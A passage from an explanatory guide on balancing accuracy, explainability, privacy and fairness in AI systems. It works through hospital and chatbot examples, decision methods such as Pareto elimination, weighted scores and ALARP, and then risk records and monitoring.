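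A hybrid model can recover most of the accuracy of an opaque model by adding an opaque correction to a readable score. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tested one on Taiwanese credit data. Its AUC was 77.6%, compared with 71.9% for logistic regression alone and 77.5% for opaque trees alone. But on East African data, the correction outweighed the readable score more often for some groups, which made their results hard to explain. The share of people with such results was 18 percentage points higher in rural areas than in cities, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among the rest.

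That finding needs careful interpretation because the model predicted who had a bank account, not who would repay a loan. The readability measure also tends to give lower scores to people with a low predicted chance of having an account, so part of the difference may come from the formula. The check is still worth copying because it shows whether one group rarely gets a clear reason.

Rudin's claim is weakest for images and language. A scorecard can't use a mammogram or a page of text until something has turned the millions of pixels or the words into meaningful features. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though developers can build some forms of readability into those models too. For most such tasks, an organisation has to rely on added explanations and thorough testing, or do without AI.

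For structured data, an organization should train a readable model first and measure any loss of accuracy in practical terms, such as missed cases. If a readable sepsis model missed 6% of cases and an opaque one missed 4.8%, a hospital with 500 cases a year would miss six more with the readable model. Its medical director could then decide whether being able to check every rule is worth missing those six cases.

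### What finance professionals treat as negotiable

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025. Ten worked at banks, five at AI vendors, and the rest at consultancies, development banks and an electronic-money firm. The researchers asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explain their ranking.

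Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements to meet before considering a system's other qualities. Cost and speed were more negotiable, though a tool that took an hour to answer would go unused. Ease of understanding determined whether staff would adopt a system and could defend its decisions. One developer who showed SHAP charts to a business team used to regression coefficients recalled that "the business would not understand it" and had to translate the charts into words. Others used language models for this, but one participant warned that the explanation may have little to do with the input.

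Some participants would accept a small loss of accuracy in return for a model they could explain. This suggests that accuracy is a condition in the sense of a minimum level, above which some of it can be traded for explainability. Explainability can also be a condition. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that financial firms would not get approval without it.

The study can't show how common these views are, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and most came from European institutions. Two participants had internal oversight roles, but none worked for an outside regulator, and the researchers didn't interview customers. Participants described their own priorities, but they may act differently under pressure, and their accounts may leave out abandoned projects. Two bank employees said that European supervisors forbid opaque models in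 decision-making, but their statements are evidence only of what they believe the rules to be.

### How explanations expose people and help attackers

NIST warns that making a system easier to interpret can conflict with privacy. The simplest case is an explanation by example: if a bank tells an applicant "you resemble these three borrowers who defaulted", it reveals something about them. A readable rule can also expose people if it covers very few of them. Anyone who knows the only patient over 90 on a ward could learn that patient's diagnosis from a published rule about "patients over 90 on this ward". The hospital can remove rules that cover fewer than, say, 20 people, or add noise to its explanations, but both make the explanations less useful for unusual patients.

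Explanations can also reveal how a model works. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 facts about an applicant. Someone who sees only the scores needs about 21 test applications to work out the weights. If every reply lists the points that each fact added or removed, one or two applications may be enough. A competitor could then copy the model, and a fraudster could calculate which false statement would raise their score most.

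Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a published scorecard leads borrowers to pay off debts, they improve their scores by becoming safer borrowers. This argument holds when changing the measured fact also changes the risk. It fails for a fraud detector that reviews transfers above €5,000, because a thief can avoid review by sending €4,900. It also fails for age estimates based on writing style, because teenagers can change how they write to seem older.

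Secrecy is weak protection in these cases, because details leak and attackers learn by trial and error. NIST's draft report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows, and an organisation can likewise test its system against attackers with and without the details. If 4% of attacks succeed without the details and 5% succeed with them, there is little reason to withhold them. If 60% succeed with them, publishing would be reckless, but the system also needs a better defence than secrecy.

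### Different disclosure for different people

The usual way to resolve these conflicts is graded disclosure, which gives each audience the details it needs for its role:

| Audience | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, types of data, error rates by group, who is responsible | Exact thresholds, personal records |
| Affected person | Their own data, how it affected the result, how to appeal | Other people's data, usually the full model |
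| Auditor | The model, test results and documents, in confidence | Personal data that the tests don't require |
| Regulator or court | Whatever it needs, including trade secrets | Material unrelated to its task |

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that, under EU law, the customer must be able to understand which of her data were used, and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help.

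Checking such an explanation may require additional information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list could show whether the company had treated her consistently, but it could also expose other people's data. The Court ruled that a company that objects to disclosing such material must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access.

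Graded disclosure makes the public depend on people it can't check. An auditor may want the organisation's next contract, and a regulator may lack the staff to look closely. If Amsterdam had treated the journalists who examined its welfare model like ordinary members of the public, the bias against parents might have stayed hidden. Secrecy can also mislead a system's users. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge as an input, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use it don't know this.

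Rudin proposes two rules that would reduce this problem. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A bank could comply with the weaker rule without publishing any model weights or customer records, and the public would learn how much accuracy the bank had gained by using an opaque model.

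## Choosing between responses when goals conflict

A bank that knows how much accuracy an opaque model adds still has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss of explanation. More testing won't settle that because, as NIST concedes, measuring a trade-off doesn't resolve it. An organisation can still narrow the choice a long way before anyone has to make a judgement about values:

1. Ask whether the conflict is real.
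2. Discard any option that another option beats or equals on every measure.
3. Discard any option that breaks a limit.
4. Compare the options that remain.
5. Settle who makes the final choice.

Suppose a second hospital uses a model that warns of kidney failure, and a tester finds that it may leak patient data. The hospital measures six options, including leaving the model alone:

| Response | Missed cases | Group gap | Leakage |
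|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 3 points | 20% |
| Strong noise in training | 18% | 9 points | 2% |
| Weak noise in training | 13% | 6 points | 5% |
| Noisy outputs | 14% | 6 points | 7% |
| Fewer fields and restricted access | 12% | 4 points | 6% |
| No AI, only doctors' judgement | 22% | 7 points | 0% |
| **Limit** | 15% | 5 points | 8% |

The group gap is the difference in missed cases between patients with and without diabetes. Leakage is the share of training records that a tester can identify. The hospital sees 500 cases of kidney failure a year and trained the model on 20,000 records, so one percentage point equals five patients a year or 200 training records.

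### Is the conflict real?

Some conflicts disappear when a team looks more closely. A one-point difference in missed cases may be due to chance, and a bad result may come from poor tuning rather than the method itself. Two goals can also seem opposed only because nobody has tried an option that serves both. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between goals such as privacy, accuracy and fairness, and not all are conflicts. Privacy and robustness, for instance, can support each other.

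It is cheaper to look for such options before building anything. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagram that links each possible model and type of data to the goals it helps or harms. In its example, a bank wants to recognise customers by voice. Adding face images would raise accuracy by 10% but reduce privacy, while switching to a neural network would raise it by 5% but make decisions harder to explain. If the bank needs only the 5% gain, it can switch to the neural network without collecting face images.

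Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go much further and argue that causal models can soften or remove many conflicts. A causal model represents what influences what, not just which facts tend to occur together. They first restate each goal as a requirement that an AI model's behaviour stay the same when something else changes. Fairness requires this when a patient's age or sex changes, privacy when one person's record leaves the training data, and robustness when the model moves to another hospital. Explainability requires that the output respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. By contrast, a model can improve its accuracy by using any pattern that helps it predict. On this view, conflicts arise because developers apply the requirements to every pattern at once and so suppress useful information along with harmful information.

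A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, would let developers apply fairness and privacy measures selectively. Binkyte and colleagues simulated 6,000 patients and predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulation, age affects readmission directly, and also through laboratory results and type of insurance. The researchers treat the laboratory route as legitimate and the other two as unfair. A standard fairness penalty applied to all three routes, so it weakened the legitimate one too and reduced accuracy. Adding noise to every input also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance.

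The causal model used only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital. It ranked first among five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method that used weaker causal knowledge and data from more hospitals ranked first on robustness.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers built the simulation, as they largely acknowledge. They gave the causal model the true graph, which nobody has for real patients, and a wrong graph could remove a legitimate signal or keep an unfair one. They tested only one simulated world with one set of numbers. In that world, fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so dropping it improved both, and the two goals never conflicted. The explainability score was the share of a model's behaviour that came from approved inputs, so a model built only from approved inputs always gets full marks. Only the causal model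 received the hospital's identity directly, which may explain why it was the most accurate despite using fewer facts about each patient.

For the second hospital, the biggest gap is in the privacy test. It measured whether an attacker could infer a patient's insurance, but the hospital worries about attackers who work out whose records were in the training data. The researchers cite earlier work in which causal models resisted such attacks better than ordinary ones, so it is plausible that a causal model would help. They did not test this, however, and they expect that formal differential privacy would typically do better. A graph also wouldn't add patients with a rare disorder to the data, so noise would still hide them.

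Even a perfect causal graph would not resolve every conflict between goals. Binkyte and colleagues accept that stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and that people may agree about a cause and still disagree about whether it is fair to use it. For example, somebody had to decide that insurance was an unfair causal path and laboratory results a fair one. Still, sketching a rough graph is an easy way to find inputs to remove because they add risk and little benefit, such as fields that make patients identifiable but barely help to predict kidney failure.

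### Discarding options without weighing them

Weak noise misses fewer cases than noisy outputs (13% against 14%) and leaks less (5% against 7%), and both have a gap of 6 points. The hospital can therefore rule out noisy outputs, whatever it cares about most. Economists call the options that remain after all such eliminations Pareto optimal.

The step is safe only if the table covers everything that matters. Staff could switch off noisy outputs in minutes, while undoing weak noise means retraining the model. If the hospital needs to be able to reverse its decision quickly, the table should have a column for that, and noisy outputs might then remain an option.

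Removing beaten options rarely leaves just one. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) applied this step to published test results for language models, and 11 of 21 models remained in one collection of tests and 7 of 8 in another.

The limits rule out more responses. Leaving the model unchanged leaks too much, and adding weak noise leaves too large a gap. Adding strong noise and not using AI both miss too many cases and leave too large a gap. Only using fewer fields together with restricted access meets all three limits, so the hospital can choose that response without weighing one goal against another, provided its tests are large enough to show that the limits hold.

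In other cases, several options meet all the limits. For example, if the limit on the gap were 6 points, weak noise would pass too. Compared with weak noise, the fewer-fields option would miss five fewer patients a year and have a smaller gap, but it would leave 200 more records exposed. There are several ways to make such a comparison, and they don't always lead to the same choice.

### Ranked priorities

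The simplest way to choose is to rank the goals, pick the response that does best on the top one, and use the others only to break ties. OpenAI ranked its goals when it put teenagers' safety above their privacy. A ranking is quick to apply, and an organisation can publish it in advance so that outsiders can check its decisions. A hospital deciding between using fewer fields and adding weak noise would use fewer fields if its top goal were avoiding missed cases, and add weak noise if its top goal were limiting leakage.

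A strict ranking ignores how much is at stake on each side. If missed cases ranked first, an option that missed one fewer patient would win even if it exposed 10,000 more records. If the hospital had set no limits, ranking missed cases first would have led it to leave the model unchanged, and ranking leakage first would have led it to give up AI. Sanderson and colleagues call strict ranking a winner-takes-all approach and associate it with "ethics washing", because an organisation can put the cheapest goal first and never examine the others.

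Treating small differences as ties can leave the hospital with a circular ranking. Suppose it ignores differences of one percentage point in missed cases and then compares leakage. Weak noise (13% missed, 5% leaked) beats fewer fields (12%, 6%). A new option that missed 14% and leaked 4% would also beat weak noise. But fewer fields would beat the new option, because a two-point difference in missed cases is not a tie. It is safer to apply the limits first and then rank the remaining options strictly.

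A less strict form of ranking is to put one goal first and then try to reduce the harm to the other. Sanderson and colleagues describe a bank that collects face images to keep impostors out of accounts and then adds security to protect the images. The added security may not be enough, so the bank should test it like any other response.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score takes every goal into account. The team multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. In the hospital's case the lowest total is best, because all three measures count harm:

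| Response | Equal weights | Leakage counts triple | Leakage counts triple, rescaled | Share of random weights under which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 33 | 73 | 3.00 | 18% |
| Strong noise | 29 | 33 | 1.97 | 0.2% |
| Weak noise | 24 | 34 | 1.50 | 2% |
| Fewer fields | 22 | 34 | 1.23 | 55% |
| No AI | 29 | 29 | 1.67 | 25% |

With equal weights, the "fewer fields" response scores highest, with 12 + 4 + 6 = 22. If leakage counts triple, the "no AI" response scores highest, with 22 + 7 + 0 = 29, although it breaks two limits. A total score can't replace limits because an excellent result on one measure can make up for an unacceptable result on another.

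Weights are also hard to interpret. One point is five missed patients or 200 exposed records, so equal weights treat one missed patient as being as bad as 40 exposed records. Tripling the weight on leakage reduces that to about 13. Few people know whether they want a weight of 1 or 3, but a doctor and a privacy officer could usefully argue about whether the number of records should be 40 or 13.

Teams often rescale the measures before adding them, for example by giving the best option on each measure 0 and the worst 1. With this scale, "fewer fields" wins even when leakage counts triple. But if the team then deletes "no change" from the table because it leaks too much, the leakage scale runs from 0 to 6 instead of 0 to 20. Every point of leakage then counts for more, and "no AI" wins again. The order of these two options therefore depends on a third that the hospital would never choose. The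 team can prevent this by fixing the scale in advance, for instance from zero to the limit.

To avoid choosing one set of weights, Steinle proposes drawing many sets at random. A computer finds the winner for each set and calculates how often each option wins. If users know roughly what matters most to them, the draws can give it more weight. In both collections of tests, GPT-4 won most often when the draws favoured robustness, and Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, won most often when they favoured privacy.

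The last column of the hospital's table shows the result if every combination of weights is equally likely. "Fewer fields" wins in 55% of the combinations, and an option that breaks a limit wins in the other 45%.

Steinle treats a model's share of wins as a trustworthiness score, but this measure favors models that excel at one goal over models that do well across all of them. Among the 21 models, ERNIE had the second-highest average but won almost no draws. A version of Open Assistant that ranked 17th on average won almost 10% of them, helped by the highest fairness score. A model's share also depends on which other models are compared. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took wins from GPT-4 in one comparison.

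Roughly half of the Pareto optimal models never won, even after 100 million draws. A model that never wins can still suit someone who judges a system by its weakest characteristic, so this result doesn't support Steinle's conclusion that only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour these models. Suppose one option misses 10% of cases and leaks nothing, another misses nothing and leaks 10%, and a third misses 6% and leaks 6%. Under any weighting of the two measures, the third option scores 6 and the better of the other two scores 5 or less, so the third never wins. But that person would choose it, because its worst figure is 6% and the others' is 10%.

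Random weights are more useful for finding out whether a disagreement matters. If the remaining choice is between weak noise and fewer fields, weak noise scores better only when leakage counts more than three times as much as each of the other measures. Staff who can't agree whether leakage should count the same as the other measures or twice as much can still agree to use fewer fields.

### As low as reasonably practicable

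British safety law instead requires an employer to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined the idea in 1949 in a case against the National Coal Board, according to *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

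ALARP differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the employer may have to adopt a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the second hospital could monitor every query to its model for £60,000 a year, preventing an average of £25,000 a year in harm from leaks. The hospital would reject the monitoring under an ordinary analysis, but under ALARP it would have to decide whether a cost 2.4 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

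No formula determines how far costs may exceed benefits. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the relevant factors, but it reports rules of thumb from its work on nuclear and other hazardous sites. Costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. The hospital would refuse the monitoring if the limit were twice the benefits and buy it if the limit were three times. HSE also expects employers to vary their assumptions. If the harm prevented could be worth anywhere between £15,000 and £40,000, the ratio of costs to benefits could be anywhere from 4 to 1.5, and the calculation would do little to decide whether to buy the monitoring.

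HSE treats such a calculation as only part of the decision. In most cases it compares the employer's precautions with recognised good practice. There may be none specific to a new technology, so the employer follows whatever good practice applies and then asks what more it could do. Many organisations that use AI are in this position.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) quantifies such a decision by comparing three ways to check X-ray images of welds. An inspector could examine every image for £350 each, a model could do it alone, or the model could refer the most serious suspected faults to an inspector. In a test, the model missed two of 64 cracked welds. The paper's figures imply that an unrepaired crack costs about £49,000 on average, so relying on the model costs roughly £1,500 per cracked weld. On sound welds, however, it saves most of the inspector's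 fee. If all the faulty welds have cracks, having the model refer the most serious suspected faults is the cheapest option when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound.

The best choice therefore depends on the project as well as the model. The researchers assumed that inspectors make no mistakes, which is unrealistic but gives the model the hardest possible comparison. But choosing the lowest expected cost leaves out the bias towards safety in HSE's rule, because it treats £1 spent on inspection as equal to £1 of expected damage.

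ALARP works well when the sacrifice is money and the gain is safety, but it helps much less when both the sacrifice and the gain involve risks to people. Moving from fewer fields to weak noise would protect 200 records but miss five more patients. A presumption in favour of reducing risk supports the move if applied to the privacy risk and opposes it if applied to the medical risk.

Extreme harms are also a problem for ALARP, the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most advanced AI, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and it presents ALARP as a way to ease this difficulty. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, so a developer could never justify declining another precaution. A developer facing such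 a risk also needs a limit on its probability, which ALARP does not supply.

### Necessity and proportionality

In EU data protection law, any processing of personal data limits the rights of the people concerned, so it has to be both necessary and proportionate. The quick guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2020), divides the test into eight steps. The four on necessity are to describe the measure, identify the rights it limits, define its objective, and choose an option that is effective and least intrusive. The four on proportionality are:

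- Assess how important the objective is and whether the measure achieves it.
- Assess the interference: how many people it affects, what data it uses and for how long, and how much it reveals about their private lives.
- Decide whether the two are in fair balance.
- If they are not, add safeguards, such as an expiry date or independent oversight.

The test is useful because it requires an organisation to look for a less intrusive option before arguing that its goal justifies the intrusion. For example, a hospital that had never tried removing data fields could not claim that it needed all of them.

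The result depends on what "effective" means. If an effective model is one that misses no more than 15% of cases, weak noise qualifies and leaks least. If it must also keep the gap within 5 points, weak noise no longer qualifies, and using fewer fields leaks least among the options that do. "Least intrusive" is also debatable, because using fewer fields leaks slightly more than weak noise but requires less data about each patient. Deciding on a fair balance is also a value judgement, and the quick guide gives no formula for it. The supervisor's longer guidelines, EDPS (2019), describe proportionality as a fact-based concept that lawmakers have to assess case by case. The EDPS toolkit on necessity is also written for lawmakers, so a hospital has to adapt it.

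Medical ethics has a similar test that covers goals other than privacy. Sanderson and colleagues summarise six conditions for overriding one goal in favour of another:

1. There is a stronger justification for the goal that takes priority.
2. Overriding the other goal has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The decision infringes the other goal as little as possible.
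5. The organisation minimises the harmful effects.
6. It treats everyone affected impartially.

The conditions are more useful for exposing a weak decision than for choosing between two reasonable options. Choosing strong noise would fail the fourth condition, because a gentler option also brings leakage within its limit while causing far fewer missed cases. But a team that wants the greatest total benefit may accept a larger gap between groups if the model misses fewer patients overall, while a team that puts the worst-off first may not. Sanderson and colleagues add that AI developers lack medicine's shared goals, long professional history and ways of holding members accountable, so the same conditions may restrain them less.

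### Deliberation with the people affected

None of these methods can reveal whether patients would rather risk a leak or a missed diagnosis, so someone has to ask the patients. Z-Inspection is a structured process in which experts and other interested people examine an AI system together. Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, used it on XPRS, a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes by showing how much each gene contributes to the risk score.

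The team began by describing how doctors and patients might use the tool. Three groups then looked for problems separately to avoid influencing one another. One covered medicine, another technology, and the third ethics, law and human rights. Each described the problems in its own words, matched them to the seven requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines, and recorded where two requirements conflicted.

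One conflict was between accuracy and privacy. Adding more genetic variants might make predictions slightly better for some patients, but protecting patients' data means using as few as possible. The medical group recommended calculating the score with different amounts of data to see whether more data made it substantially more accurate. This is good advice because an experiment can then settle part of a dispute about values. If a small set of variants predicts almost as well as a large one, using the small set protects privacy with little loss of accuracy.

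The assessment team clearly concluded that XPRS was not yet ready for clinical use, but did less to resolve the conflicts between goals. It found that the tool needed thresholds for accuracy and reliability but didn't set any, so a later developer could not use the assessment alone to decide whether a new version was good enough.

Deliberation also depends on who takes part. The published log of workshops and meetings lists scholars and other experts but no patients, although the researchers call for patient feedback. Two of the five members of the medical group had written the paper that introduced the tool. That is normal when developers and critics design something together, but it weakens the process as an independent check. The ethics group used ChatGPT to draft a list of human rights risks. It included points that earlier discussions had missed, but it needed extensive correction, and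 no one in the group could explain where its entries came from.

The people affected can change the options as well as choose among them, which is the strongest reason to consult them. Kidney patients might ask for the right to keep their records out of training, which would add a row to the table. They could also tell the hospital that its limit on missed cases is too high. But consultation takes time, the patients who attend may differ from those who don't, and they may disagree with each other. The hospital should therefore consult them while it is still listing options and setting limits, and explain beforehand how it will decide if they can't agree.

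### Who decides

Sanderson and colleagues warn that, without a policy, individual developers often settle conflicts between goals according to their own preferences, and that many are unaware they are making a trade-off. They recommend that governments and standards bodies set general rules, organisations turn these into policies, and practitioners apply the policies to particular systems.

In a hospital, engineers can find and test the options, but neither they nor someone responsible for only one limit should choose between patients' privacy and patients' safety. A privacy officer deciding alone would probably favour weak noise, and a medical director would probably favour fewer fields. The choice belongs with someone responsible for both goals, such as the chief executive or a committee that includes both officers and patients' representatives. Nobody whose pay depends on releasing the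 model should have the final say.

The hospital should choose how to compare responses before it sees the results. Ranked priorities, weighted scores and a necessity test can all be reasonable and still lead to different responses, so a team that chooses the method afterwards can justify almost any response it already prefers.

### When every option breaks a limit

Suppose the second hospital lowers its leakage limit from 8% to 5%. Fewer fields now fails because its leakage is 6%. Weak noise just meets the new limit, but its gap is still one point too large, so no response in the table passes.

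The hospital should first look for a new option, starting with the responses that narrowly missed a goal. Using fewer fields is one point over the limit for leakage, but three points under the limit for missed cases and one point under the limit for the gap. Adding a little noise might reduce leakage enough while keeping the other two within their limits. Alternatively, the hospital could keep weak noise and lower the alert threshold for whichever group the model misses more often. That would narrow the gap but cause more false alarms, which the table doesn't include. Either combination is a new response and needs its own tests.

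The hospital could also use the model for only one group of patients, if weak noise keeps missed cases within the limit for that group but not the other. The other patients would depend on doctors' judgement, so this helps only if doctors do better than the model for them.

The hospital can legitimately change a limit if its reason would have been good before the tests. For example, it may have set the leakage limit at 5% assuming that outsiders could query the model, and later restricted access to ten staff. The fact that nothing passes is a reason to re-examine the limits, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

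Stopping the use of an AI system is not always the safe choice. When Amsterdam stopped using its system, it returned to its own biased process. In the second hospital, doctors without the model miss 22% of cases. That is 50 more patients a year than with the model using fewer fields, and the gap between groups is also wider.

The hospital still has to treat patients while it looks for a better option. If it set the 5% limit itself, it could use fewer fields for a fixed period, such as three months, tell patients that leakage is above the limit, and monitor every query. If the limit comes from the law, the hospital can't make that exception, but it could still lawfully use weak noise, strong noise or no AI. Weak noise exceeds the hospital's own limit on the gap by one point, while strong noise and no AI each exceed two of its limits by more than one point.

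## Recording the decision and watching its effects

The second hospital's three-month exception will end on time only if someone still knows why the hospital made it and what was supposed to replace it. A decision record preserves this information even if the engineer who ran the tests has left. NIST's playbook advises organisations to document the basis for trade-offs between characteristics, but it provides no form for doing so.

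Suppose an online furniture shop has a chatbot that handles 20,000 conversations a month, a fifth of them in Spanish. It sometimes misstates the refund rules. The shop builds a version that answers only from its help pages and passes other questions to staff, then runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past conversations. Its record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
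| Decision and date | Use the help-pages-only version from 1 December 2026 |
| Options considered | No change; help pages only; the same, but after translating the pages into Spanish; no chatbot |
| Effect on the treated risk | Wrong refund advice fell from 60 to 15 in 1,000 conversations (95% interval after the change: about 1% to 2.5%) |
| Side effects | Handovers to staff rose from 11% to 16% in English and from 16% to 35% in Spanish; staff read more customers' messages |
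| Limits | Wrong advice, 3%: met. Language gap in handovers, 10 points: broken, at 19 points (interval: 12 to 26) |
| Who gains | About 900 customers a month who would have had wrong advice |
| Who bears the residual risk | About 300 customers a month who still get wrong advice; Spanish-speaking customers, who more often wait nine minutes for staff |
| Reason | Waiting three months for the translation would give about 2,700 more customers wrong advice |
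| Dissent | The head of support wanted to wait, and doubts that the translation will be ready on time |
| Who answers for it | The customer service director; the chief executive signed the exception to the language limit |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, when the Spanish pages are due, or earlier if a trigger is reached |

The record should include the rejected options because the reasons against them may stop applying. If the shop ruled out closing the chatbot because customers would then wait 40 minutes, hiring more staff would make that option worth reconsidering. Recording dissent also helps reviewers. If the translation is late, they will know that the head of support predicted it and can ask what else that person expected. The record should also name the method the shop used to choose, such as a ranking or a weighted score.

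### Who may accept the remaining risk

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) reserves acceptance for risks within an organisation's tolerance. The organisation has to mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk beyond that. The shop therefore can't accept its language gap unless someone with authority over the limit grants an exception, with an end date and a plan for getting back within the limit.

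The guidance leaves each organisation to decide who signs. In its example of a federal agency, a system's owner may be responsible for the risks while an "authorizing official" is accountable for them. Risk officers compare what remains with the tolerance set by senior leaders, and senior management makes the final decision on any further action. The shop could turn this into a scale of authority:

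| Residual risk | Example | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Within limits, minor harm | Chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | Product manager |
| Within limits, serious for the person harmed | Customer misses the refund deadline for a €2,000 sofa | Customer service director |
| Breaks an internal limit | Language gap in handovers | Chief executive, for a fixed period |
| Breaks the law | Chatbot refuses refunds that the law guarantees | Nobody |

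The level of authority needed to accept a risk should depend on how bad the harm could be, as well as on the average loss. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing €10 million averages €10,000 a year, which a product manager might be allowed to approve. Teams can also get around approval limits by dividing a risk into parts. If a manager may accept up to 100 wrong answers a month, five separate acceptances permit 500, so someone more senior needs to see the total.

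### What to tell buyers and users

People other than the signatory also bear the residual risk. NIST's playbook advises suppliers to tell the organisations that buy or use a system about its residual risks, requirements for safe operation, known limitations and any suggested warning labels. When errors emerge later, the people affected should also learn whether the supplier has repaired those errors and how to get the repair.

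If the furniture shop sold its chatbot to other shops, it could disclose that the chatbot gave wrong refund advice in 15 of 1,000 test conversations and passed Spanish-speaking customers to staff about twice as often as English-speaking ones. A buyer could then put more Spanish-speaking staff on duty. A disclosure that "AI can make mistakes" would be almost useless, because disclosure helps only people who can act on it. Customers need something different, such as a link to the refund rules beside each answer, so they don't have to guess whether the answer is right.

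### The entry in the risk register

A risk register is a running list of an organisation's risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST released on 22 October, explains how registers of technology risks feed into the enterprise risk profile, which senior leaders use to compare risks of different kinds. The draft covers "super intelligence" alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, and comments close on 7 December (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026). Participants at a NIST workshop on AI and cybersecurity had generally agreed that AI risk belongs in an organisation's existing risk management.

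The draft aligns with NIST's 2025 guidance, which includes a template for a register. With most of its fields, the chatbot's entries might be:

| Field | Treated risk | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number and priority | 41, moderate | 42, high |
| Description | Chatbot misstates refund rules, and customers lose money | Chatbot passes more Spanish questions to staff, and customers wait |
| Category | Reliability | Fairness |
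| Likelihood | 300 conversations a month | 1,400 conversations a month |
| Impact | €30 each | Nine minutes each |
| Exposure | €9,000 a month | 210 hours a month |
| Response | Mitigate: answer only from help pages | Mitigate: translate help pages |
| Cost | €5,000 | €15,000 |
| Owner | Customer service director | Customer service director |
| Status | In place | Exception until 1 March 2027 |

Any side effect of a risk response needs its own entry in the record, or people will overlook it when the response works. NIST recognises that responses can introduce new risks, and gives the example of an extra login check that improves security but slows people's work.

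The October draft encourages organisations to express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. This helps with budgets, but it can hide harm to outsiders. The 210 hours are customers' time and cost the shop almost nothing, so entry 42 would drop to the bottom of a register that counted only the shop's losses. The shop should record the harm in hours next to any financial figure. A register is only a summary, and NIST suggests linking it to a "risk detail record" of assumptions, people and dates. The decision record can serve as one.

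### Monitoring and triggers

After the change, a team that watched only refund advice would see an error rate of 1.5% and conclude that all was well. NIST's playbook recommends testing systems after launch for reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and its cybersecurity guidance adds that organisations should keep measuring the risks they have accepted. The shop could set a trigger for each characteristic, meaning a result that reopens the decision:

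| Characteristic | What the shop watches | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Wrong refund advice in 500 conversations a month | 15 or more |
| Safety | Replies to reports of dangerous furniture | One wrong reply |
| Security | Staff attempts to trick the chatbot into granting refunds | One success |
| Privacy | Replies containing another customer's details | One case |
| Fairness | Language gap in handovers | Over 25 points until 1 March, then over 10 |
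| Explainability | Refund answers that link to the right rule | Under 95% |
| Accountability | Old replies that staff can trace to a model version | Under 99% |

A trigger can miss real increases in errors and can also raise false alarms. If the true rate of wrong advice stays at 1.5%, a monthly sample of 500 will contain 15 or more errors about one month in 100. If the rate rises to 4%, the trigger will catch the increase in the first month about nine times in ten. Lowering the trigger to ten errors would detect smaller increases but would cause a false alarm about one month in five, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

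All these measures detect harm after it has happened. NIST also recommends leading indicators, which give a warning beforehand. For the chatbot, one might be the number of questions that match no help page. Some events should reopen the decision without any measurement, such as the supplier replacing the underlying model or the shop changing its refund rules.

The organisation should decide in advance what happens next. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) regroups the playbook's suggested actions by task. Five of those actions are about retiring systems or components, mostly because they exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. The playbook also recommends having a backup, preserving evidence, looking for the root cause and setting criteria for bringing the system back. It gives no numerical threshold for switching a system off, so the organisation has to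 choose one. The organisation also needs to test the backup, because if the shop has too few staff to handle 20,000 conversations, it can't switch the chatbot off without breaking its limit on waiting times.

### Why a good balance can fail later

Drift is a change in a system's performance or trustworthiness after launch. It can happen because the world changes, people use the system differently, or its makers update it. Trade-offs are especially vulnerable to drift because they depend on several quantities at once.

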